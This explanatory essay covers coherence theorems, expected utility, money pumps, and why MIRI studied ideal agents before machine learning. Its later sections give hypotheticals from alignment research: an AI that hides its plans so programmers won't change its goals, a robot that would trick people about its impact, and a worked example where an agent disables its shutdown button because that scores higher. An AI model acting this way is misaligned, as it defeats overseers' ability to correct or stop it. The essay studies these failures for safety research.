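# Why coherence theorems led early AI-risk researchers to study ideal agents before machine learning

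## Expected utility, money pumps and the research choice of the 2010s

AI-risk research studies how very capable AI systems might cause large-scale harm and how people might prevent it. From about 2008 to 2018, only a few people did this work, with little money. The systems that worried them did not exist yet, so they had to decide what to study in the meantime. They could study ideal agents, which are mathematical descriptions of good reasoning and decision-making in any machine, or they could study the learning systems of the day, whose behaviour came from training on data or reward, and hope that the lessons would carry over to later systems.

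The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, co-founded by the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, chose to study mainly ideal agents. Its donors faced the same choice whenever they gave, as did the university researchers who took up the subject and, later, safety researchers at companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

Studying existing AI systems was a less obvious choice then than it is now. In 2008 programs could beat the best human chess players, but they used search procedures that people had written for chess. In 2012 a neural network (a program made of many simple units, with connections that are adjusted during training) beat its rivals by a wide margin at labelling photographs. By 2015 DeepMind had an algorithm that could learn dozens of Atari video games from the screen and the score, and in March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat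 Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Each trained system still did only one narrow task. Researchers had no general-purpose AI to inspect and didn't know whether these networks were early versions of one.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's technical agenda and its answer to this problem. They argued that most of the work of making smarter-than-human systems safe could not begin until there were working designs for them. In the meantime, they thought researchers should look for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. They admitted that early work might prove irrelevant, but thought that not preparing was riskier.

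A plan like that needs some fact about future AI systems that holds however people build them. Expected utility theory seemed to offer one. Yudkowsky made the connection in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk that he gave at Stanford in 2016. Sufficiently advanced agents, he argued, will behave as if they have utility functions, and this justified discussing them in those terms "rather than framing our discussion in terms of Q-learning". (Q-learning is a standard method by which a program learns, through trial and error, how much reward to expect from each action.)

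*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper that MIRI hosted, makes the same distinction in a footnote. The paper is about a future AI whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs, not the reinforcement learners of the time, which only maximized expected reward. Such a learner might take control of its own reward signal. It might also never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

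### Utility functions and lotteries

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number. A lottery, in the technical sense, is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, so almost any real action counts as one. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

An expected-utility maximizer always picks the action for which this average is highest.

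The numbers assigned to outcomes must represent more than a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why with two fair coin flips. The first leads to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and the second to outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which makes the second flip look better.

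Lotteries supply the missing information. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility depends on what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would make the traveller indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of ¼·0 + ¾·1 = 0.75.

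Suppose a travel agent offers the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a draw with a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam. The draw has an expected utility of 0.6, which is less than Bangkok's 0.75, so the traveller should take Bangkok. If the chance of Cardiff rises to 80%, the draw is worth 0.8 and the traveller should take it. Changing the scale doesn't change any of these decisions. For example, if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is worth 4, and the traveller should make the same choices.

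### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

All of this takes for granted that the traveller judges lotteries by their averages. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived that assumption from four conditions on preferences, which LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* lists compactly:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
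- **Transitivity.** If the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. (The Bangkok measurement relied on this.)
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when whatever happens otherwise is the same in both cases.

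An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

Philosophers do not accept all four axioms without argument, and much of their doubt concerns completeness. It requires a rational agent to be able to compare, for example, two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether rationality requires this depends on what a preference is. If preferences are only patterns of choice, an agent automatically satisfies completeness, since it has to choose something. If they are judgements about what is better, an agent may have no judgement about some pairs. The ambiguity matters for AI systems because people can observe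 their choices, but their judgements, if they have any, are much harder to find.

The theorem is a representation theorem, which means it starts from preferences the agent already has and supplies numbers that summarize them. Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 because of what the traveller would choose, and that number is not the reason for the choice. The theorem does not settle which outcomes an agent should prefer. Someone who loves Amsterdam and dreads Cardiff can satisfy the axioms just as well, and so can an agent that cares only about winning at chess. The theorem also includes no claim about machines in particular, or about what happens to an agent that breaks the axioms.

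### The money pump

The usual argument that violations matter is that they leave the agent worse off by its own standards. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* works through an example with taxis and credits the original argument to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The article appeared on Arbital, an explanatory website where Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment.

Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, it pays $50 for a taxi to San Francisco, then $50 to go on to San Jose, then another $50 to return to Berkeley. It has spent $150 to end up where it started, and because its preferences haven't changed, it would pay to make the same trip again.

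The agent wants money, or things that money buys, and it has ended up in the same place with less money. Its trip is a dominated strategy, because it could have stayed in Berkeley and done better by its own preferences. Recognizing the waste therefore doesn't require judging the agent's taste in cities. The example assumes that the agent values money consistently, though not cities. It also assumes that the agent takes every ride that looks like an improvement on its present position. An agent that foresaw the whole loop and refused the first taxi would keep its $150.

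Circular preferences violate only transitivity. Yudkowsky's Stanford talk, as transcribed by MIRI, also gives an example that violates independence, a version of the Allais paradox. Most people offered either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million take the certain million. When the options are a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most choose the chance at $5 million. But the second offer is the same as tossing a coin and making the first offer only if it lands heads.

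No utility function over sums of money fits both answers. If getting nothing has utility 0, choosing the certain million requires u($1m) > 0.9·u($5m). Choosing the 45% chance requires 0.45·u($5m) > 0.5·u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9·u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first inequality.

An agent with these preferences can be money-pumped. Before a fair coin is tossed, a switch determines whether the agent will get $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million if the coin lands heads. The switch is initially set to the certain million. The agent prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so it pays a cent to move the switch. Once the coin lands heads, the agent prefers the certain million, so it pays another cent to move the switch back. It has lost two cents, and the switch is in its original position.

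In this debate, a "coherence theorem" is a result that is supposed to generalize these cases by showing that any agent that cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A later essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes that any such theorem exists. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not one as it stands, because dominated strategies do not appear in it and money-pump arguments have to be added separately.

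### Three meanings of "maximizer"

Much of the later argument depends on three claims that people have used the same word to make: that an observer can describe a system as a maximizer, that the system computes and maximizes a utility function, and that it is goal-directed.

Rohin Shah shows in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behaviour satisfies the describability claim. A system's policy specifies which action it takes after every possible history. Shah defines U(h, a) as 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and as 0 otherwise. The system then scores 1 at every step, and any system that acts differently scores less. By this construction, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches is a perfect maximizer. The same is true of a brick, because every object maximizes the function that rewards exactly what the object does, as *Comment on Coherence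 arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, an online reply to Shah, observes.

An explicit maximizer internally stores a utility function, calculates expected utilities from it and acts on the result. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals in this way. At Stanford, Yudkowsky made the weaker claim that advanced agents behave *as if* they had utility functions, which leaves open how they work internally.

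Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directedness as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Most of the worry about AI risk comes from this property, because a system that steers towards an outcome in many different situations has a reason to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off.

Explicit maximization does not guarantee goal-directedness in this sense. An ordinary chess program scores positions and plays the move with the best score, but it does not try to stop its owner from switching it off. An agent can also be goal-directed without explicit maximization. People build careers and raise children without calculating expected utilities, and many of them give the Allais answers. On describability, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI*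 (2021) concludes that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour, because any behaviour is consistent with coherence.

The claims are easy to confuse, as an early example shows. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation, Omohundro (2009) describes a chess-playing robot that resists shutdown, copies itself onto other machines and steals resources so that it can play more chess. He then uses the expected utility theorem to help explain this behavior. But he had already assumed a goal at the start of the talk, when he defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Anyone who wants to predict that advanced AI systems in general will act like the chess robot needs a separate reason to expect them to have goals of that sort, and money pumps do not obviously provide one.

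### From Omohundro to Shah

- **March 2008.** Omohundro presents his argument in Memphis, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, and the proceedings carry his paper the same year. He applies it to every AI system under discussion there, whether people build it from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.
- **2014.** Soares and Fallenstein cite Omohundro's paper on the opening page of MIRI's agenda, for the point that more resources help with nearly any goal.
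- **May 2016.** Two months after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky gives his Stanford talk. Its opening argument, in MIRI's transcript, carries the heading "Coherent decisions imply a utility function".
- **2018.** Shah publishes his critique on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. He grants that a much smarter agent should look coherent to humans, who could hardly spot a mistake that the agent itself had missed, and denies that this makes it goal-directed.

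## How the argument from coherence to maximization runs

The taxi trip shows that circular preferences can cost an agent money, but predicting that advanced AI systems will not have such preferences also requires a reason to expect that something will stop the losses. Omohundro's reason was self-improvement. He argued that a system that can rewrite its own program has an incentive to make its choices consistent, because inconsistent choices waste resources it could have used for its goals.

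Yudkowsky assumes less in his version of the argument on Arbital. The agent can begin with a jumble of conflicting drives, and the corrections can come from its programmers or its training as well as from the agent itself. His argument has four steps:

1. An agent whose choices fit no consistent set of probabilities and utilities will, in some situations, do things that visibly leave it worse off by its own preferences.
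2. Strong and general optimization removes this kind of waste wherever a better alternative is cheap to find.
3. If humans can work out in advance that an advanced agent would waste something, then the agent, or the process that produced it, can work this out too and remove the waste.
4. People today therefore cannot name a specific incoherence that an advanced agent will have, and they should reason about it as if it were coherent.

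"Optimization" here means any process that keeps changing a system so that it does better by some standard, such as programmers fixing faults, a training algorithm or natural selection. The conclusion is that forecasters should not expect a future agent to waste its resources in any particular way unless they have special knowledge of its design.

### Two cents on a switch

For a loss that involves no circular preferences, Yudkowsky uses the Allais paradox again, with longer odds than in his Stanford talk. Two ten-sided dice, one for the tens and one for the units, produce a number from 00 to 99. There are four gambles:

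| Gamble | Winning numbers | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 00–99 | 100% | $1 million |
| 1B | 10–99 | 90% | $5 million |
| 2A | 90–99 | 10% | $1 million |
| 2B | 91–99 | 9% | $5 million |

Gambles 2A and 2B offer the same prizes as 1A and 1B, but at a tenth of the probability. Most people offered the first pair choose 1A, while most people offered the second choose 2B.

As with the coin, either choice is reasonable on its own, but no utility function fits both. Taking 1A implies that going from nothing to $1 million is worth more than nine times as much to the person as going from $1 million to $5 million, which may well be true of someone with modest savings. Taking 2B implies that it is worth less than nine times as much.

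In the experiment Yudkowsky describes, half the subjects face the first pair of gambles and half face the second. Because the assignment is random, a majority for 1A in one group and for 2B in the other implies that at least some people would make both choices.

An agent that would make both choices can lose two cents on a switch here too. The switch starts at 2A, and the agent pays a cent to move it to 2B. If the tens die then shows a 9, the agent is in effect choosing between 1A and 1B, so it pays another cent to move the switch back.

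An agent that never touched the switch would do better on every possible roll. When the tens die shows a 9, both agents end up with 2A and win $1 million, but the one that used the switch has paid two cents. When the die shows anything else, neither agent wins, and the one that used the switch has paid one cent. The switching agent's strategy is therefore dominated, and it costs an average of 1.1 cents per game.

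An agent with Allais preferences loses out only if somebody offers it the switch. AI Impacts includes this qualification when it restates the argument, saying that an incoherent agent does worse in at least some situations, though those situations may never arise.

### How the waste would disappear

Coherence theorems can affect a real system's behaviour only through some mechanism, and Grace identifies three main ways this could happen. The agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences, the process that creates it may favour coherent designs, or coherent agents may have a competitive advantage over incoherent ones.

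None of these routes requires anyone to know decision theory. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently advanced agent to discover the coherence theorems, as humans have, but his argument on Arbital doesn't depend on this. An agent that has just spent $150 on taxis going round in a circle may notice that its money is gone. Its programmers may also notice, and correct the behaviour to avoid paying for more taxis. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, a version that saves the money collects more reward, so training strengthens that behaviour. In each case, the agent becomes more coherent as a by-product of removing a particular loss.

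How strongly competition selects against incoherence depends on how much the incoherent agent loses. In a comment on another Arbital page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2015) imagined a race between two AI projects that the more productive one wins. If productivity varies randomly between projects, with a typical spread of a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of being the more productive. He added that the handicap would matter more in a longer contest, where luck evens out, or against more rivals. Christiano was estimating the effect of a different kind of handicap, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent that wastes 5% of its resources on incoherent choices, so that waste would rarely decide a single race.

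Humans are an awkward case for the argument because natural selection worked on their brains for a very long time and still left them with inconsistent preferences. Psychologists can reliably get people to state such preferences in the laboratory, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, especially when they bury the circular questions among others. A defender can answer that selection was not general enough, since hardly anyone in human prehistory lost food or children by giving the Allais answers. That is plausible, but it makes the argument depend heavily on the condition that optimization be "strong and general enough". Unless researchers can measure the strength of optimization separately, they can explain away any remaining incoherence by calling the optimization too weak.

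Yudkowsky allows for an exception. Some method of building AI might be powerful enough to produce an advanced agent, yet certain to leave one particular kind of incoherence in it. The incoherence would last only if the agent also left it alone when improving itself.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

The argument also compares the agent with the people who are trying to predict it. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines the comparison. An agent is efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer could systematically predict in advance. The definition covers both beliefs and actions:

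- **Epistemic efficiency.** The observer cannot predict the direction in which the agent's estimates will be wrong.
- **Instrumental efficiency.** The agent's strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy that the observer can think of.

Neither property requires the agent to be right. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, so its estimate would be off. But if a human had good grounds to expect the estimate to be 10% too high, the superintelligence could use the same grounds to lower it. The remaining errors would be ones the human could not have anticipated.

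Share prices already behave roughly like this. A large, heavily traded company's share price can be badly wrong and can fall sharply when traders discover the error. Yet hardly anyone can reliably predict 10% changes over the next month, because traders who saw one coming would buy or sell until the price had moved. Most economists would doubt anyone who claimed they could, and Yudkowsky wants people to be at least as doubtful of anyone who claims to know which way an efficient agent's estimates will err.

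Markets are a precedent only for estimates, because a share price does not choose a course of action. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million on setting up a market and get a nuclear power plant design that no human could improve. For strategies, Yudkowsky turns to chess in Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, which compares a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. A fairly strong amateur could sometimes beat the older engine, and might notice that it moved its queen more often than was necessary to win. "It likes to move its queen" would then be a useful description, because it would help the amateur predict the engine's mistakes.

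The same amateur can find no such habit in the engine from 2015. If it makes a strange move, the amateur should conclude that the move is better than it looks. The amateur can still usefully describe the engine only as playing moves that are likely to win. This is what Yudkowsky means when he says that advanced agents will look like maximizers. The engine looks this way as much because of the amateur's limits as because of its own strength.

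The description would have been less reliable for a grandmaster with several hours to think. Chess programs of the time played far better than any human, but some of their apparent mistakes were real, and people did not automatically dismiss a claim that a human had found a better move. The same program was therefore efficient relative to the amateur but not relative to the best human analysts, and it was efficient only at chess. Yudkowsky reserves "efficient", without qualification, for an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain. Such an agent would almost surely be superintelligent.

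Efficiency changes how people should argue about what an AI would do. A common example in this literature is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Suppose one person predicts that it will follow plan X, and another thinks of plan Y, which would make more paperclips. Plan X is now a poor prediction, unless one of them has misjudged the plans. Plan Y isn't a safe prediction either, because the AI may have found an even better plan.

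Yudkowsky suggests picturing the paperclip maximizer as a time machine that looks ahead to see how many paperclips each possible action leads to, then takes the action that leads to the most. He thinks this makes people more likely to ask whether trade with humans really would yield more paperclips, while people who picture a mind are tempted to imagine persuading it that trade would. The comparison exaggerates the AI's abilities, since a time machine could find any encryption key at once by looking ahead to see which one works. Yudkowsky offers it only as a way to think about how the agent chooses.

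One reader of the article on efficiency tried to prove that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. The reader assumed that the AI corrects any bias it knows about and is better than humans at predicting its remaining errors. If humans could predict one of those errors, the AI could predict it too, and would already have corrected it. The reasoning works, but the second assumption nearly contains the conclusion, because it already makes the AI better than humans at predicting the AI's errors. An AI might be brilliant at chemistry but poor at predicting its own mistakes. To be efficient at every task, the AI would also need to be able to consider every hypothesis and useful strategy that a human could. Otherwise, people could predict some of its errors even if it was far more capable than they were at most things.

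### Why corporations fail the test

Large corporations look like a good test of the argument because they are powerful, pursue something like a goal, and face competition that penalizes waste. Yet outsiders can often see their mistakes. A company's share price commonly rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had known for years to be a mistake. These investors could profit from an error in the share price by trading, which would correct the error. They had no similar way to profit from correcting the company's strategy, so the mistake remained.

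Having many people work together helps much more with some tasks than with others. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single Boeing engineer could, because thousands of people can work on separate parts. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have picked its strongest player, but it probably would not have played much better than that person. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and companies are often worse strategists than their smartest employee.

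The people who run a company also have their own interests, so an executive may turn down a profitable plan because it carries a risk of personal legal trouble. Few firms have tried internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes such as whether a product will ship on time, and Yudkowsky suspects that managers dislike having the market's forecasts prove better than theirs. He concludes that neither corporations nor the humans in them meet the conditions of the coherence theorems.

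He uses this to reject the popular claim that corporations are already superintelligences. But the example also weakens the idea that power and competition are enough to produce coherence, since corporations have had plenty of both. On his account, corporations differ from AI because a company cannot rewrite the human brains that do its thinking, whereas an AI may be able to improve its own algorithms. So the prediction of coherence depends heavily on something being able to directly change how the system makes decisions.

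### What the argument leaves open

The prediction does not include perfect rationality, which Yudkowsky accepts would take too much computing power for any real agent. He illustrates this with the rule of probability that A and B together can never be more likely than A alone. Suppose that A is a mathematical theorem and B is a lemma, a smaller result that makes A easy to prove. An agent that has not thought of B is asked how likely A is, and it answers 40%. It is then asked about A and B together. The mention of B points it to the proof, so it answers 60%. The agent never believed anything contradictory at any single moment, but a human who compares the two answers can see that they break the rule.

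Yudkowsky considers two ways to keep the prediction despite such cases. The first is that there may be a theory of rationality for agents with limited computing power, which advanced agents would strictly obey as far as humans could tell. He finds this plausible but admits that it leaves a large gap, because nobody knows what the theory would be. The second is to claim only that humans will not be able to predict any large and specific violation in advance. He writes that any practical conclusions should probably rest on this more modest claim. In a later debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which *Agency and Coherence* quotes, he similarly describes a powerful system as an "imperfect bounded shadow" of a higher structure, in this case utility.

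The argument does not require the machine to contain a utility function, only to behave as if it had one. This makes Yudkowsky's version easier to defend than Omohundro's but less useful to researchers, because an agent that looks coherent from the outside could have almost any internal design.

Yudkowsky lists further ways in which the prediction could fail. An agent might have incoherences that do it no harm, so removing them would not be worth even a little computing power. Humans might be able to predict these incoherences, though nobody could exploit them. There might also be an unknown, superior alternative to probability theory and decision theory. He sees no serious rival at present, but he does not think humans have been around long enough to rule one out. Because so many kinds of mind are possible, he even expects that the argument does not apply at all to at least some highly optimized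 designs.

Because of these doubts, he warned on Arbital that a safe method of building AI should not rely on the agent being coherent unless it has other safeguards in case that assumption is false. He also thought that if safety required an incoherent agent, people might be able to build one, but it would be difficult because they would have to stop both the training process and the agent from removing the incoherence.

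### Powerful systems that nobody optimized

The largest gap in the argument is between "powerful" and "sufficiently optimized". The argument is about agents that have gone through strong and general optimization, but people worry about agents powerful enough to threaten human survival. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* connects the two groups with a separate premise and gives two reasons for it, either of which would be enough. The practical ways of building a very capable agent probably involve a great deal of optimization, and an agent that is already very capable would probably optimize itself.

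The premise fails only if both reasons fail at once. Yudkowsky's example is a system that becomes powerful by running known algorithms with an enormous amount of computing, and that people somehow prevent from modifying itself or building other agents. He thinks the restriction would be the harder part. People would have to limit what the system could do, or design it to accept such limits.

Yudkowsky gave the premise a probability of 75%. So even if every other step were certain, this argument alone would make it only 75% likely that a relevant powerful agent will look coherent. That is high enough to guide research, but much less certain than a theorem.

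It is also hard to decide which systems count as highly optimized. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, is a known algorithm that is already extremely good at its one task. Running it on a bigger computer would not make it any less optimized. A large neural network is harder to classify. Its programmers apply a known training algorithm with a great deal of computing power, which seems to fit Yudkowsky's exception, but training is itself a strong optimization process, which seems to fit his rule. Whether the network counts may depend on how general the training is, and the premise includes no test for that.

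### Does danger begin at efficiency?

In the discussion below the article on efficiency, one commenter questioned whether the concept mattered much for safety. The participants' names are missing from the archived discussion, but Christiano probably wrote the objection and Yudkowsky the reply, since the objector mentions "many of our disagreements about safety" and the two were debating each other by name elsewhere on Arbital in December 2015.

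The objector takes epistemic efficiency to mean, roughly, being smarter than humans in every way. But most arguments about the dangers of AI concern systems that are smarter than humans in *some* ways. Neither the safety problem nor a system's economic value seems to change in kind when the system goes from being smarter in some ways to being smarter in every way. The main change is that humans find it harder to contribute anything useful. Efficiency is therefore enough to produce many of the effects people worry about, but hardly any of them require it.

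The same comment contains the more surprising claim that the safety problem is *easier* if the AI is assumed to be smarter in every way. The objector was willing to assume, at least as a first step, that the AI is epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate, and traced many of the two sides' disagreements to this assumption. It may be appealing because designers could then rely on the AI to understand whatever an ordinary person would, including what people meant by an instruction. An AI with patchier abilities might design a dangerous chemical without understanding why people didn't want it.

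The reply defends efficiency mainly as a tool for reasoning. It argues that we should expect efficiency from an agent with enough raw cognitive power, and that market prices and game-playing programs are understandable precedents. The concept also gives a quick answer to predictions that a very capable AI will follow a plan a human can already improve on, and it distinguishes superintelligences from much weaker systems such as corporations. The reply concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than people need for their conclusions, but adds that an AI that is efficient in no domain does not matter, because it could not even play superhuman chess.

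This last point does not fit the article above it, according to which chess programs far stronger than any human still made moves that humans might improve on. Those programs were superhuman at chess but not efficient relative to all humans. They were efficient relative to most people, and if that is all the reply means, it agrees with the article but no longer answers the objection, because a system could be efficient relative to most people, and dangerous to everyone, while experts could still find systematic errors in its behaviour.

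The objection doesn't refute the prediction that the most capable agents will be coherent, but it does make timing matter. If dangerous systems arrive before efficient ones, the first dangerous systems may have predictable faults. A theory of coherent agents doesn't cover such faults, so researchers would have to find them by studying the systems themselves.

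## From the prediction to a programme of agent theory

The prediction that advanced agents will look coherent to humans doesn't by itself favour one kind of research. Someone could accept it and still study neural networks. MIRI's choice to study ideal agents therefore needed further premises. Its researchers stated some of these outright, others have to be inferred from their writing, and one comes from a critic.

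### The steps between behaviour and research

If coherence comes from removing waste, it should appear in any system whose waste has been removed, whether people built it from neural networks or theorem provers. Researchers could then develop a theory of coherent agents before anyone knew how to build one. This argument is a simple reconstruction from two sources. Soares and Fallenstein supply the practical part, since they chose problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face, but they don't give a coherence theorem as their reason. Yudkowsky supplied the theoretical part at Stanford, where he argued that coherence justifies describing future agents by their utility functions.

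A different premise explains why MIRI didn't expect to learn much from weak systems. In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky argues that a system's behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is more capable. In his hypothetical example, programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and at first it can do this only by making people happy. After an upgrade, it works out that heroin would produce more smiles, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. After another upgrade, it plans to alter people's brains so that they make their own opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover. By now it also understands that the programmers would change its goals if they knew, so it behaves reassuringly. After each correction, the system appears to work well. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky compares relying on such observations to drawing balls from one barrel to learn what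 is in another.

Yudkowsky's reason is that a smarter system has more options to choose from, which would be just as true of a system with incoherent preferences. He brings in coherence only through an earlier remark that agents behave as if they had utility functions once they have lost most of their plainly bad behaviour. A reader could easily infer that the learning systems of 2016, which still had plenty of bad behaviour, were the wrong systems to study. Yudkowsky doesn't draw that inference when he tells the fable, so this version of the premise is also a reconstruction.

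The most sweeping premise comes from Shah's reconstruction of what Yudkowsky had meant. In February 2019 Richard Ngo published *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, a post about Shah's critique. In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai, who had devised one of the decision theories that MIRI studied, asked what larger conclusion the coherence argument was supposed to support. Shah answered that if any intelligent agent must maximize expected utility, then mathematics fixes everything about a superintelligent AI except its utility function, and designers can influence the AI only through that function. On this view, researchers could rule out any approach to safety that works in some other way. Shah thought this was Yudkowsky's main reason for making the argument.

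Dai objected that in his Arbital articles on systems that nobody has highly optimized, Yudkowsky had explicitly allowed for powerful agents that are not maximizers. Shah conceded that he might have missed a distinction, but said he would still bet at even odds that he had the gist right. He also thought that many AI safety researchers held the view, whether or not Yudkowsky did.

Another difficulty with the reconstruction as an account of MIRI's thinking is that MIRI's agenda treats how an ideal agent should reason and decide as unsolved. This would be strange if its researchers believed that mathematics had already settled everything except the agent's goal.

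These premises would matter little if ordinary AI research were going to produce the theory anyway. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it might not, because crude methods could be good enough to build a smarter-than-human system but not to make one safe. Their example is causal reasoning, the standard way to work out what would happen if an agent acted differently, which considers only the action's physical effects. They think systems that rely on it could be very capable and still make systematically bad decisions.

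They therefore limited themselves to problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that mattered specifically for safety. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because an active research community was already working on it. They also left out problems they could safely hand over to a capable AI later. An automated engineer could help improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor. But if an AI had reasons to deceive its programmers, they could not safely ask it to work out how to remove those reasons.

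It was less clear who would use the results. In *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a discussion with the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky asked whether the theoretical work was likely to directly affect how AI turned out. Yudkowsky replied that he had never had much hope of going to some random AI project that was about to destroy the world thirty years later and giving it results that would make its AI safe. Karnofsky suggested that the work was also meant to attract the right people, and Yudkowsky more or less agreed.

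### A robot that fills a cauldron

Yudkowsky's Stanford talk on 5 May 2016 shows how MIRI got from coherence to specific research problems. He begins with Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Every action carries a tiny chance of harm, so a robot that obeyed the law literally could never attend to anything except preventing harm. His more basic objection is that the law is not a utility function.

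Yudkowsky also explains utility functions with the example of a hospital administrator who has $1.2 million to spend. The administrator could pay $1 million for a sick child's liver transplant, or spend the money on other things, such as $500,000 to maintain the MRI machine. If no rearrangement of the budget would save more lives, the administrator's choices must be consistent with a single price per life, where the hospital buys everything that saves lives for less and nothing that costs more. When psychologists gave people a similar choice to consider, many were angry that the administrator would even think about it. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who refuses to act as if there were such a price will save fewer lives than the money could have saved.

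He then describes a robot that, like the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, has to fill a cauldron. He gives it a utility function that is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The robot calculates the expected utility of every available action and performs the best one. This makes it an explicit maximizer, which is more than the coherence argument predicts.

The robot's function leaves out most of what its owner cares about. MIRI's slides give the owner's function extra terms, including −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if the result is funny and −1,000 if someone dies. These omissions do little harm while the robot can only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, because both functions rank full above empty. Once the robot has more options, the action that its function ranks highest may be one its owner would hate.

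The task also has no natural end. The robot keeps pouring because a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected utility than a 99.9% chance.

One repair is to subtract a penalty for side effects, so that a full cauldron is worth 1 minus the robot's impact on the world. But this requires a definition of impact. Yudkowsky first tries counting the things in the robot's model of the world that its action affects. This works until the robot learns about gravity and discovers that moving anything affects every particle within reach. All its actions then carry the same penalty, which makes the penalty useless.

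He next tries measuring how far the robot's action *a* moves each thing from where it would have been if the robot had done nothing (∅):

Impact(a) = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(∅)‖

Under this rule, a robot that cures a patient's cancer has a reason to make sure the patient still dies, because the patient's survival would change the death statistics. Chaotic systems cause a different problem, because almost any action will completely change next year's weather. The molecules in the atmosphere will end up somewhere else anyway, so the rule gives the robot no reason not to put them wherever it likes. The robot would also have a reason to trick people into thinking it had done nothing.

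### The suspend button

If nobody can write a safe goal, people may at least want to be able to switch the robot off. In Yudkowsky's story the robot builds other robots so that the cauldron will be full even if something happens to the first one. Each extra robot makes a full cauldron slightly more likely, so the robot would build them even without a survival instinct.

A small example with invented numbers shows where the motive comes from. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent and shutting down is worth 0. There is a 20% chance that someone will press the button, and the agent can disable the button at a cost of 1. Its two options have these expected utilities:

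- Leaving the button alone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Disabling the button: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent disables the button, although its utility function includes nothing about buttons or staying alive. Its designers could respond by assigning some utility to shutdown. The table shows what happens for three values, assuming the agent can also press the button itself and the act of pressing doesn't reduce its utility.

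| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 | 10.4 | 9 | 12 |

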